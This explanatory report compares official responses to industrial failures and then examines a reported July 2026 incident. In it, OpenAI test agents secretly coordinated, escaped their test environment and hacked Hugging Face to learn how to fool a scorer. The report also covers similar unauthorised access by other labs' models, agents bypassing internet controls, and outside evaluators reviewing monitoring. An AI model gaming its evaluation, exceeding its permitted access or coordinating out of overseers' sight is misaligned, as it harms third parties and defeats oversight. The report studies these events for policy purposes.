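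China, the European Union and Canada grounded the plane before the FAA did so on 13 March 2019. It could not carry passengers in the United States again until after the FAA lifted its order in November 2020. Levin (2020), in *Boeing crashes were the “horrific culmination” of multiple mistakes, House report says*, put Boeing's losses in the billions of dollars.

Airbus gained much less than Boeing lost, at least at first. Boeing delivered 806 airliners in 2018 and only 380 in 2019, while Airbus's deliveries rose from 800 to 863. Airbus already had years of orders to fill and could not quickly build hundreds more planes. From 2020 on, the pandemic makes the comparison much less informative. Airlines that had bought the MAX also lost money, though they had not designed the faulty software.

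The grounding was not an overreaction. Officials had already tried a milder response after the first crash, when they told pilots how to deal with the problem and let the plane keep flying. The grounding also didn't apply to Airbus planes or Boeing's other models. It lasted a long time partly because investigators kept finding new problems.

#### The 2020 certification law

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. *Division V*, a summary from Senator Cantwell's office, shows that most of the law applies to manufacturers in general. They must tell the FAA about any system that moves the flight controls without a pilot's command, and can be fined up to $1 million if they don't. The FAA must approve the manufacturers' employees who act on its behalf, and supervisors who threaten those employees can be fined. The law also singled out Boeing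 by setting up an expert panel to review its safety culture. The FAA could use the panel's findings to take away the company's authority to check its own planes.

The general rules were reasonable because the faulty checking system also covered other manufacturers. Whether they justify their cost is harder to judge. The summary lists about $80 million a year in authorised federal spending. If the law prevents one disaster as deadly as the two MAX crashes combined every 20 years, it saves 346 lives in that time. At $11 million a life, roughly the value American transport officials used at the time, that is worth about $3.8 billion, or $190 million a year. The law would be worthwhile if it cost manufacturers less than about $110 million a year. Their actual costs, including slower approvals, could be higher or lower, so this estimate doesn't show whether the law as a whole is worthwhile.

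### When the harm spreads

Who bore the consequences of one firm's failure depended mostly on whether officials could tell the firms apart, whether other firms shared the fault, and whether there were records to check.

| Failure | Could officials tell firms apart? | Did others share the fault? | Could officials check records? | Who paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gelsinger's death | Only partly | Yes, in late reporting | Poorly, because many reports were missing or late | Penn heavily, other laboratories lightly |
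| Leukaemia cases | Yes | Yes, in the type of virus | Yes, from patients' later health | American trials using the same technique, for about three months |
| Cruise accident | Yes | No evidence of it | Yes, once they had the full video | Cruise |
| 737 MAX crashes | Yes | Not in the plane, but possibly in the checks | Yes, after a long investigation | Boeing heavily, other American manufacturers lightly |

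Being careful protects a firm least when the fault lies in technology it shares with others. The laboratories that stopped their trials in 2003 could have had perfect records and still been using a dangerous virus. Good records still helped, because they let officials limit the halt to one technique and ease it after a few months.

A failure can also harm other firms when it exposes a weak regulator. Once Congress learned how little the FAA knew about Boeing's design, it had reason to worry about what the agency had missed elsewhere, even though planes from Airbus and smaller American manufacturers did not contain MCAS. An AI accident could have the same effect if it showed that officials had relied on a developer's own tests.

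Being well known probably also helps a firm avoid blame for a rival's failure. Newspapers could name Cruise and Boeing, and most readers would know that Waymo and Airbus were different companies, whereas few people could have named two gene therapy laboratories.

Leading AI developers are well known, but otherwise they look more like gene therapy laboratories. They train their models in similar ways, so a dangerous behaviour in one developer's models may well exist in others. Outsiders also have few comparable records of accidents and near misses. A careful developer would find it hard to prove quickly that its models were safe. The official response to the AI intrusions of July 2026 would soon test this.

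As in the worked model, independent evaluation could show officials which companies to spare. Before anything went wrong, the evaluators would have to know how each company tests and monitors its models, and even then they could not help much if every model had the same flaw.

### The case for rules that follow disasters

Industries often call regulation an overreaction, and they have a motive to, because it costs them money. A company can add up that cost, but nobody can name the people who would have died without the regulation. The same bias may affect AI developers' warnings about hasty laws.

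Rules that follow disasters have also saved many lives. In 1937, the American company S. E. Massengill sold a liquid medicine made with a poisonous solvent, which killed more than 100 people. The next year, Congress required all drug makers, including the many that had poisoned nobody, to show that a new drug was safe before selling it. In the early 1960s, this law allowed an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, to keep thalidomide off the American market while she asked for better evidence. The drug caused severe birth defects in roughly 10,000 babies worldwide, but very few of them were in the United States.

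The drug law shows that a law's main benefit can come decades later, from protecting people against a danger lawmakers had not foreseen. Anyone judging it in 1940 would have seen most of its drawbacks and missed that benefit. Still, one famous success can't show that most such laws are worth having.

Officials can also do too little. After the Lion Air crash, FAA analysts estimated that the 737 MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed MCAS. The agency let the plane keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. Less than five months after the Lion Air crash, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed, killing 157 people. Grounding the fleet in November 2018 would have prevented those deaths, though many people would have seen it as an overreaction.

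## The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026 and the official response

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. (An agent is an AI model that uses software tools to carry out tasks with little supervision.) As with robotaxis and gene therapy, officials could either act against one company or tighten the rules for all companies. By mid-November they had begun several inquiries and lawsuits, most against OpenAI, but no court had ruled on the intrusion and Congress had passed no law.

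### Five days of attack and a week of silence

On 8 July, OpenAI set tens of thousands of agents to work on ExploitGym, a collection of hacking problems that measures how well a model can attack software. Each agent was supposed to work alone. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that about 1,200 of them found an unauthorised way to communicate. These agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI had not released, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is now public.

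OpenAI did not notice the intrusion at the time. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) gives the main dates.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 11–13 July | The attack is at its height |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the break-in |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data is affected |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool inside OpenAI raises an alert |
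| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence that its own agents were responsible |
| 21 July | OpenAI says so publicly |
| 26 August | OpenAI and the outside investigators publish their reports |

OpenAI admitted responsibility within a day of finding the evidence, which compares well with Cruise's silence about the worst part of its accident. But Hugging Face had announced the break-in three days before OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm. OpenAI later acknowledged that its system had also accessed four other public services, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*.

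### Why the agents did it

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, which also studies AI risks. At OpenAI's invitation, they spent six days at its offices and examined about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning. They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them free use of its model for the analysis, a benefit they valued at about $400,000.

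They trace the attack to the design of the test. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of its target programs cannot be broken into in the intended way. Agents given an impossible task looked for ways to cheat, and some had large enough computing budgets to keep trying for days. Once the agents found one another, they divided up the work.

Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents had already worked out how to produce answers, but wrongly believed that an automatic scorer would check how they had got them. The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. The Decoder and other outlets had earlier reported that the agents broke in to steal the answers. Many agents recognised that the attack was out of bounds, but more than 90% of the agents using the shared channel during the main attack joined in.

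OpenAI chose the period that the three investigators could study and agreed with them on seven questions. The questions did not cover OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation or its planned repairs. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, though the investigators could state whether it had removed anything important. They wrote that OpenAI had removed nothing important apart from the redactions they pointed out.

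The investigators also had to use GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, to read most of the records, which weakens their findings. They noticed no lies in its analysis but could not rule them out. Their report is good evidence of what the agents did and why, but they did not investigate whether OpenAI had been careless.

### Precautions that OpenAI already had

The best evidence on that question is OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, which concludes that the protections on the company's public products would have detected the incident as unsafe. OpenAI therefore knew of a suitable precaution and was already using it on those products.

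OpenAI had a reason to relax some protections during the test, since nobody can measure a model's hacking ability if it refuses to hack. But monitoring a model doesn't make it refuse, so OpenAI could have let the models attempt the problems and still stopped them when they tried to access systems outside the test.

OpenAI also had earlier warnings. Agents had been using unauthorised channels during training since May, and on 26 June some gained full control of an internal system. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. The company has conceded that, with hindsight, some of these signs could have led to an earlier response.

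In July, more than two days passed between the agents' first messages and the start of the main attack, so even a slow alarm would have left time to shut the test down. OpenAI might also have reduced the danger by leaving out the tasks most likely to be impossible, or by giving each agent a smaller budget.

The intrusion was therefore probably preventable. Nobody yet knows how to train a capable model that will never try to cheat, so OpenAI could not have been sure of preventing the attempt, but it could probably have contained it within its own systems. This conclusion relies heavily on OpenAI's own account, although the company had little reason to exaggerate how easily it could have caught the problem.

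It is less clear that competition was to blame. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, accuses OpenAI of putting growth and rapid development ahead of safety. That would fit the claim that competition tempts companies to weaken their safety commitments, but OpenAI's staff may instead have trusted the test's containment too much.

### What the other developers disclosed

Anthropic announced on 30 July that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations during tests. According to MeriTalk, the models had reached the internet from test environments run by outside companies. Meta acknowledged that one of its models had hacked another company after a mistake in setting up a test gave it internet access. Google also disclosed an incident.

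OpenAI's admission probably made some of these disclosures more likely. Anthropic's disclosure came nine days later, although the faulty tests went back to April, according to Anadolu Agency. Once one developer has found such a problem, others have good reason to search their own records. Admitting to the problem also does them less harm when it no longer looks unique, and they risk more if someone else reveals it first.

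The timing is the only real evidence for this, and some of the disclosures might have come anyway. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* had already described dozens of incidents of agents misbehaving across all the major AI companies, so outsiders who read it would not have thought the problem was confined to OpenAI.

Each new disclosure also helped OpenAI, which could argue that the whole industry had the same problem. A developer that comes forward therefore helps the public but makes it harder for officials to see it as one of the careful developers. If it expects officials to impose the same rules on every firm that admits a problem, it may prefer to keep quiet.

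### Inquiries, lawsuits and a bill

An official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the Federal Trade Commission, which investigates unfair business practices, is examining Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. That inquiry reportedly began before OpenAI disclosed the intrusion, so it is poor evidence of a backlash. Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry in September into OpenAI's part in the intrusion.

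There was also a hearing in Australia, which had its own grievance. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that California alleges OpenAI's models accessed non-public data from Australian government websites in June.

A coalition of state attorneys general wrote only to OpenAI. According to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, they demanded that the company preserve its records, protect employees who report wrongdoing, and stop the kind of testing that led to the breach until it could show such testing was safe. Their letter did not have the force of a court order.

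Some lawmakers wanted rules that would apply to all AI developers. In early September, ten House members from both parties cited escapes by AI agents when they asked their leaders to speed up oversight bills already before Congress, as ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* reports. On 23 September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a bill that would permanently ban AI systems more capable than humans.

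The table shows how far the main American actions had got by mid-November.

| Action | Aimed at | Stage reached |
|---|---|---|
| FTC inquiry | Several developers | Confirmed on 30 September |
| Senator Hawley's inquiry | OpenAI | Opened in September |
| Florida's request for a court order | OpenAI | Filed in September, undecided |
| Sanders and Casar's bill | All developers of advanced AI | Proposed in September, not passed |
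| Lawsuits by eight states | OpenAI | Filed in October |
| Lawsuit by nonprofits | Five developers | Filed on 12 November |
| California's lawsuit | OpenAI | Filed on 16 November, no ruling |

Not all of these lawsuits began with the intrusion. According to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*, Florida sued OpenAI in June over harm to children. In September, the state asked the judge to stop the company from developing new models without outside oversight. The eight states' complaint is also mainly about ChatGPT's effect on its users, but they want the court to stop OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can show that those models are aligned with human values.

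The nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division together. They want a court to halt the development of new AI models, citing the recent incidents and the companies' statements that AI might destroy civilisation. If they won, even a developer with a perfect record would have to stop.

#### California's case

California Attorney General Bonta sued under two state laws, one against unfair or misleading business practices and one against public nuisances (conduct that harms a community or a large number of people). His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous, in a flawed environment and without proper oversight.

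The accusation of deception matters most for safety commitments. Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested its models under strict controls and constant monitoring, while failing to follow its own internal policies. If he can prove this, a court could punish OpenAI for breaking promises that no law required it to make. That would give other developers a reason to keep their promises, but it would also give them a reason to promise less, as California's safety law does.

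According to the complaint, OpenAI also told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK notes that this is the company's own count of losses of control, not of confirmed attacks on outsiders. Bonta accuses OpenAI of refusing to describe all the incidents and of answering his subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted messages.

OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the company had worked extensively and openly to understand the problem, and that the suit seemed to single it out over a challenge every major AI laboratory had identified, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*.

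California wants the court to order changes in how OpenAI operates, make it give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, and fine each defendant $2,500 per violation. The two named defendants would each owe $200,000 if the court counted each of 80 incidents as a violation, or $2.5 billion if it found that OpenAI had misled a million customers and counted each customer instead. An order to change how OpenAI tests its models could matter more than a $200,000 fine.

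#### The bill for a ban

Under the Sanders and Casar bill, developers would have to pause work on advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules and could review models. They would then need the department's approval before deploying a model. A company that broke the law could be dissolved, and individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years. Some AI company employees support the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI and an engineer at Google DeepMind, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

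The bill had little chance in September, when Republicans controlled Congress. Democrats won back control in the November elections, and Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* reports that they stressed the need to regulate AI. But unfinished bills lapse when the new Congress meets in January, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce theirs. They would also need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto. Trump told the United Nations in September that his government would encourage superintelligence, "not rein it in", as quoted in Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*.

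### What fell on OpenAI and what fell on everyone

State officials mostly blamed OpenAI, while lawmakers and campaigners were more likely to blame the whole industry. Sanders' office justified the bill by citing incidents at Anthropic and Meta as well. These reactions are weak evidence of what ordinary people thought. A voter who distrusted every AI company after July may have done so because of job losses or harm to children, and a lawsuit against OpenAI doesn't show that OpenAI's customers trusted Claude or Gemini any more than before.

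The evidence so far only weakly supports the backlash claim. OpenAI faced the largest legal threats that followed directly from the intrusion, while its rivals faced a lawsuit from private groups, an inquiry that seems to have begun before it, and a bill with poor prospects. Illinois' audit law will apply to the whole sector, but the state passed it in the same month as the intrusion, too soon for the intrusion to be the main reason.

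Trout doubted the claim because a government might shield an industry it thought vital, and that doubt looks stronger. The Trump administration did not need to rescue anyone in 2026, but it preferred encouragement and a voluntary agreement with six companies over new restrictions.

Four months is a short time, though. Congress passed its aviation law 21 months after the second 737 MAX crash, and its law on reporting dangerous chemicals nearly two years after Bhopal. The intrusion also hurt far fewer people than those disasters. If a mild failure brought demands for a total ban, a failure at a bank or hospital might lead to laws much faster.

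OpenAI itself may help the backlash spread. When Florida asked the court to restrain OpenAI, the company said it wanted rules for the entire industry and "not just one company". It may be sincere, and it is right that other developers' agents have escaped from tests. But a firm at fault also gains if its competitors face the same restrictions, because it loses less ground to them. In the worked model, rules that cost each firm 20 hurt the careless firm much less than a penalty of 40 that it pays alone.

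California could spare Waymo because nothing suggested that it shared Cruise's fault. That reasoning did not extend to every other AI developer, since Anthropic and Meta had admitted to similar failures and no outsider had comparable records of how each company contained its tests. A rule requiring all developers to isolate and monitor dangerous tests would therefore not be unfair just because it applied to firms other than OpenAI.

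### The price of pausing

In August, OpenAI announced that it had paused for two weeks the training that prepares its latest models for release. It also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. In late September it paused training of its most capable models again and said it would not resume until it had additional safeguards. Press Trust of India linked this second pause to an agent that bypassed the company's internet controls during training.

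By mid-November, the authorities had imposed no penalty on OpenAI for the intrusion, but these pauses had almost certainly cost it money. If California won and the court counted only 80 violations, OpenAI's two named entities would pay $400,000 in fines between them. Delaying a leading model by a few weeks could easily cost more than that in lost sales, and computers reserved for training cost money even when idle. Nobody has published a reliable estimate of the pauses' total cost.

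The pauses served OpenAI's own interests as well as the public's. Agents had also broken into OpenAI's own systems, so the company needed better controls to protect itself. It was facing several investigations, and a judge might be less inclined to order a pause if the company had already begun one. The threat of official action may therefore have been part of the reason for the pauses, even though no official ordered them.

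The pauses are still evidence against the strongest version of the temptation claim, which holds that a developer never gives up time that its rivals can use. But OpenAI paused after its agents had attacked outsiders. Pausing when the first warnings came in May and June would have been better evidence that it was willing to give up that time for safety.

### Too strong, about right or too weak

The main argument that the response was too strong is OpenAI's complaint that California has singled it out. The company disclosed the incident quickly, invited outsiders in and published a detailed account, and Bonta then used some of its admissions against it. Other developers may conclude that being open will get them sued. But California says OpenAI withheld most of what the state asked for, and a company shouldn't escape responsibility for a preventable break-in because it admitted to it afterwards.

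As a response to the intrusion alone, the proposed ban could be an overreaction under the test used for gene therapy and aviation, because much narrower rules on testing would probably stop most similar intrusions. But its sponsors are worried about a far worse catastrophe, so it makes more sense to judge the bill against that risk. For example, a pause that cost $500 billion would be worthwhile if it cut the chance of a catastrophe causing $100 trillion of harm by more than half a percentage point. People who disagree about the bill mostly disagree about whether AI poses a risk that large, and the intrusion alone can't settle that.

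One can reasonably defend the first few weeks of the official response. Officials concentrated on the company whose agents did the damage, the courts will test the evidence before imposing anything, and Congress did not rush through a badly written law. This defence gets weaker the longer the court cases take, because OpenAI and its rivals are meanwhile building more capable models.

The nonprofits think the response was far too weak, and argue that no other industry is allowed to regulate itself while making products that could kill everyone. A more modest version of this criticism is hard to answer, because OpenAI's own report identified protections that would have caught the attack, yet four months later no federal law required any developer to use them during tests. Requiring them would burden developers much less than a ban, and those that already monitor their tests properly would have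 to change very little.

METR proposes that companies keep systematic records of such incidents and that independent researchers investigate the worst, or at least review the company's own findings. OpenAI cooperated with METR and Redwood's work by giving three invited researchers about 1,300 unredacted records of its agents' work. Bonta, who had the power to issue subpoenas, says he received mostly blog posts and redacted messages. A company has reason to be more open with people who cannot sue it, but it can also decide which questions they may ask.

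## Outside evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI, autumn 2026

The three researchers who investigated the Hugging Face intrusion spent six days at OpenAI. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised a more lasting arrangement with embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer with access to its internal systems and staff. Both companies had signed agreements by mid-November, but OpenAI's terms were narrower than its chief executive had suggested.

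### From a promise to a dispute over editing

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made his promise on 12 September in an essay that also asked AI companies to slow down. He wrote that evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control". The same day, Sam Altman of OpenAI offered evaluators "employee-like access", and his company soon added that they should have "editorial independence".

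In private, both companies asked for much more control over evaluators. On 5 October they were still seeking strict control over what evaluators published, according to The Indian Express, which cites two people familiar with the talks. The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. Proposed precautions included having company employees watch the evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working at two developers at the same time.

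Anthropic said the description did not fit all its talks. It said evaluators it already knew chose their own methods, reached their own conclusions and decided what to publish. It kept the right to approve newcomers' reports while those evaluators learned how its models worked. OpenAI said it wanted only to remove confidential information, not to approve whole reports, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. Anthropic's reply partly confirms the story, since approving a newcomer's report is a form of editorial control.

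The companies had some reason to worry, because information that helps evaluators judge a model can also help rivals improve their own. But the evaluators had some bargaining power, since both companies had made their promises in public. More than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, signed a letter asking that evaluators control their own findings, get broad access and be protected from retaliation. One person said Anthropic's position had shifted by 8 October. The company announced its terms a week later.

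### What the companies agreed to

Anthropic is setting up three tiers of evaluators, according to CNA. Those in the first tier investigate a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the second get more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can require redactions, but the evaluators may challenge them in public. Those in the third have similar publication rights and access close to an employee's.

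METR is so far the only evaluator in the third tier. Six of its staff have Anthropic laptops and office space. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with the six as they would with colleagues who work on similar risks.

OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November, the day California sued it. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks. Apollo Research will study whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will look for bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards) and will separately assess the company's monitoring. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's tests of how its models behave. Goodfire, which studies what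 happens inside AI models, will help OpenAI find and correct faults during training.

| | Anthropic's first tier | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI's four evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to systems | Enough for a narrow question | About the same as Anthropic's risk-assessment teams, except for customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Selected models, code, training data and monitoring records, depending on the task |
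| Access to staff | More limited | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Apollo can talk to staff approved in advance, and to others if it involves OpenAI |
| Who pays | Anthropic's criteria rule out funding from the developer | METR's donors | METR's donors for METR, unclear for the others |
| Who may publish | The evaluator, if Anthropic approves | METR, with no veto for Anthropic | The evaluators, after OpenAI's redactions |
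| What the company may redact | Anthropic must approve the whole report | Information in narrowly defined categories | Confidential information, which for Apollo can include the evidence behind a conclusion |
| Can the evaluator dispute a redaction? | Only in a report that Anthropic approves | Yes, in public, without revealing the information | Apollo can explain how it affects the conclusions |

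METR has much more freedom at Anthropic than Apollo has at OpenAI. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's terms. They stop OpenAI from removing a finding just because it is unfavourable, but Apollo may not publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

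This rule could keep readers from learning about broken promises. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a team skipped a safety test to meet a launch date. A skipped test may leave no record, so Apollo might have only the engineer's word. If OpenAI declined to confirm the engineer's account, readers would learn that OpenAI had refused to confirm a claim, but not what the claim was.

Anthropic compared its arrangement to stationing government inspectors inside the largest banks. The comparison is too favorable to Anthropic, which chose METR and isn't legally required to keep it on, while banks can't choose their inspectors. Even government inspectors can become too friendly with the people they inspect. A 2009 review for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, led by the finance professor David Beim, found that its examiners often deferred to the banks they supervised. METR's staff face the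 same risk because they share an office and confidential information with Anthropic's staff.

### The criticism of OpenAI and three dismissals

Mowshowitz was glad that OpenAI had let in four capable evaluators without being forced to, but concluded that the agreements fell short of Altman's promise. He noticed that OpenAI's announcement mentioned the voluntary White House accord of September but not Altman's promise.

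Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four evaluators seemed able to talk to employees. None could read the Slack messages in which the company's staff discuss their work. She said conversations with staff help evaluators find their blind spots (Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*).

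Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objected that OpenAI could in many cases approve a research team's members and choose which staff they spoke to. It also pointed to a footnote in which OpenAI conceded that METR's assessment would be narrower than the one METR had proposed in October. The magazine isn't neutral, since its parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but these objections rest on terms that OpenAI and the evaluators published.

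It is fairly ordinary for a company to approve the evaluators' team members, since any company would want to vet people who will see its most valuable secrets. Letting the company choose whom they can interview is more damaging, because the staff most worried about a broken promise may be the last ones it would put forward. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to talk to other employees, that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

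OpenAI had also fired three employees who worked on safety. They said they feared the company was retreating from its promise to embed evaluators. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for the outsiders investigating the Hugging Face intrusion. He called Altman's offer of employee-like access "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back".

OpenAI defended the programme in its reply to NPR but did not explain the dismissals. Neither account shows that the three lost their jobs for supporting outside scrutiny. But evaluators depend on insiders who know where the records are and will answer awkward questions. Losing one of those contacts makes the work harder whatever the reason, and other employees may become more careful about what they say.

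### What the evaluators had published

A good sign of an evaluator's independence is that it publishes findings the company would prefer to keep quiet. METR did fairly well by that standard at Anthropic, even before it became an embedded evaluator. In May 2026, it reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on AI doing AI research, and wrote that the report did not adequately support its conclusion (METR (2026)).

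METR's main complaint was about a survey of how Anthropic's staff used the company's models. It said that too few people had answered, that the questions were too coarse, and that its earlier research had shown people struggle to answer such surveys accurately. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of AI speeding up research substantially before automating it fully.

METR's *Updates* lists two reviews of Anthropic's next risk report, from August. The first (20 October) covers the danger of models acting against people's wishes in high-stakes settings, and the second (5 November) returns to AI research. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), METR compared the public version of the August report with a private one and other unpublished data, and found that the public version "overall understates the level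 of acceleration that was occurring".

METR and Redwood Research also found weaknesses in OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents, and OpenAI said it had since fixed them, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. SecureBio has published a pilot review of Anthropic's February risk report and is now reviewing the August report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons.

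Most of this work began before the autumn agreements, so it provides little evidence of how well their terms will hold up. Apollo has promised two reports on OpenAI, but its pilot lasts only four months.

### Measuring how fast Anthropic is moving

METR's most widely reported finding came from a separate study inside Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October. METR wanted to know whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and by how much. Faster progress would leave less time to prepare safeguards for each new model.

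Anthropic gave METR test scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power and training methods, surveys of its staff, and forecasts for a future model. METR also interviewed about 15 key employees on topics agreed in advance, excluding the most sensitive ones. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld data it considered too sensitive.

The clearest evidence came from an index that Anthropic uses to combine scores from many tests into one number. METR found that Anthropic's models' scores on this index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

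Anthropic had reported a figure of 1.7 when it released its Haiku 5.5 model. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that the public has not seen. Someone who tracked only the models on sale would therefore have underestimated the change.

METR judged overall that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. That range is rightly wider than the confidence interval, which does not account for doubts about whether the index measures the right thing. The index mostly reflects tasks whose answers are easy to check, and models may have improved faster on these than on other kinds of work. The earlier pace may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent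 pace look faster by comparison. But progress could speed up further if AI takes over more of the research.

The cause of the acceleration is less clear. METR was confident that computing power had not started to grow faster. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, but stressed that this figure was very uncertain.

Anthropic's staff believed AI was helping them far more. In informal polls, users of the company's best internal model estimated that AI made them around 12 times as productive, on average (The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*). METR treated these answers as very weak evidence because people had given them with little thought, and because a faster employee does not make the whole company equally faster. A researcher who writes code in an hour instead of a day may still have to wait a week for an experiment to finish.

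METR saw no convincing sign that limits in research methods, computing power or data would stop progress over the next 12 months. It was not confident, because its view had changed several times as it received more information.

Anthropic's remaining promises to delay apply to models that can compress two years of AI progress into one. METR estimated that Anthropic had made roughly two years of progress in the past year. According to Mowshowitz, Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that Anthropic seemed to have already crossed its policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

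Whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold may depend on how one reads the policy. If AI caused 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9, it would account for a rise to only about 1.7, just short of two years of progress in one. Even if Anthropic has crossed the threshold, whether it has to delay depends on its rivals. Few outsiders would have known to ask about the threshold without METR's study. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder who oversees the policy, said Anthropic would soon publish its own analysis of where it stood.

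### What Anthropic removed, and why

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Under the study's terms, Anthropic could remove anything not already public, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had removed material and whether the findings depended on it. METR said the public therefore had to rely on its judgement more than it considered ideal.

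McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He said the information was redacted because it was commercially sensitive and because explaining exactly what was driving the acceleration "risks handing out a road map for others to go faster".

The second reason is strong. In Armstrong and colleagues' race model, information about capability can make rivals take more risks, and a list of the methods that had doubled one company's pace would be more useful to them than a test score. But the published finding may spur rivals too, since they can learn from it that Anthropic has found some way to move faster. Commercial sensitivity is a weaker reason, because it could cover almost anything a company would rather not discuss. Outsiders cannot tell which of the two reasons explains a particular redaction.

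Someone other than METR and Anthropic could read the full report without passing it to competitors. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving unredacted audits to boards and, in some cases, regulators. Mowshowitz would like Congress to subpoena METR's report. Either step would let another reader check whether the redactions hide only technical methods.

The headline finding was also partly welcome to Anthropic, which was preparing to go public. News that a company is improving its products twice as fast as before can please investors, even though it may alarm people who worry about AI. Anthropic's willingness to let METR publish that result is therefore weaker evidence of openness than its willingness to let METR criticise its risk reports.

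McCandlish said the study was separate from the embedded evaluators Amodei had promised. METR's October agreement with Anthropic allows redactions only in narrow categories, so future reports should contain much more of the evidence. If they are just as heavily redacted, the new terms will have made little practical difference.

### Who chooses the evaluator and who pays

The best evidence on whether payment affects an auditor's honesty comes from pollution audits in Gujarat, India. Many factories there had to hire a private auditor each year to measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported high pollution could lose a customer.

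The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment and published the results in 2013. They randomly divided 473 factories into two groups. One group of 240 kept the old system. For the other 233, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund and sent independent engineers to repeat some of their measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

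Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for particulates, the fine solids in smoke. Independent engineers measured pollution at the same factories and found that 59% exceeded it. Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to pass a factory that was actually over the limit.

Factories under the new system also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, a modest amount compared with the usual differences between factories. The reduction came mostly from the worst polluters, which had the most to fear from the regulator.

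Audit firms that worked under both systems during the experiment reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement probably didn't come simply from attracting more honest people. But Duflo and her colleagues introduced random assignment, the common fund and the repeated measurements together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed.

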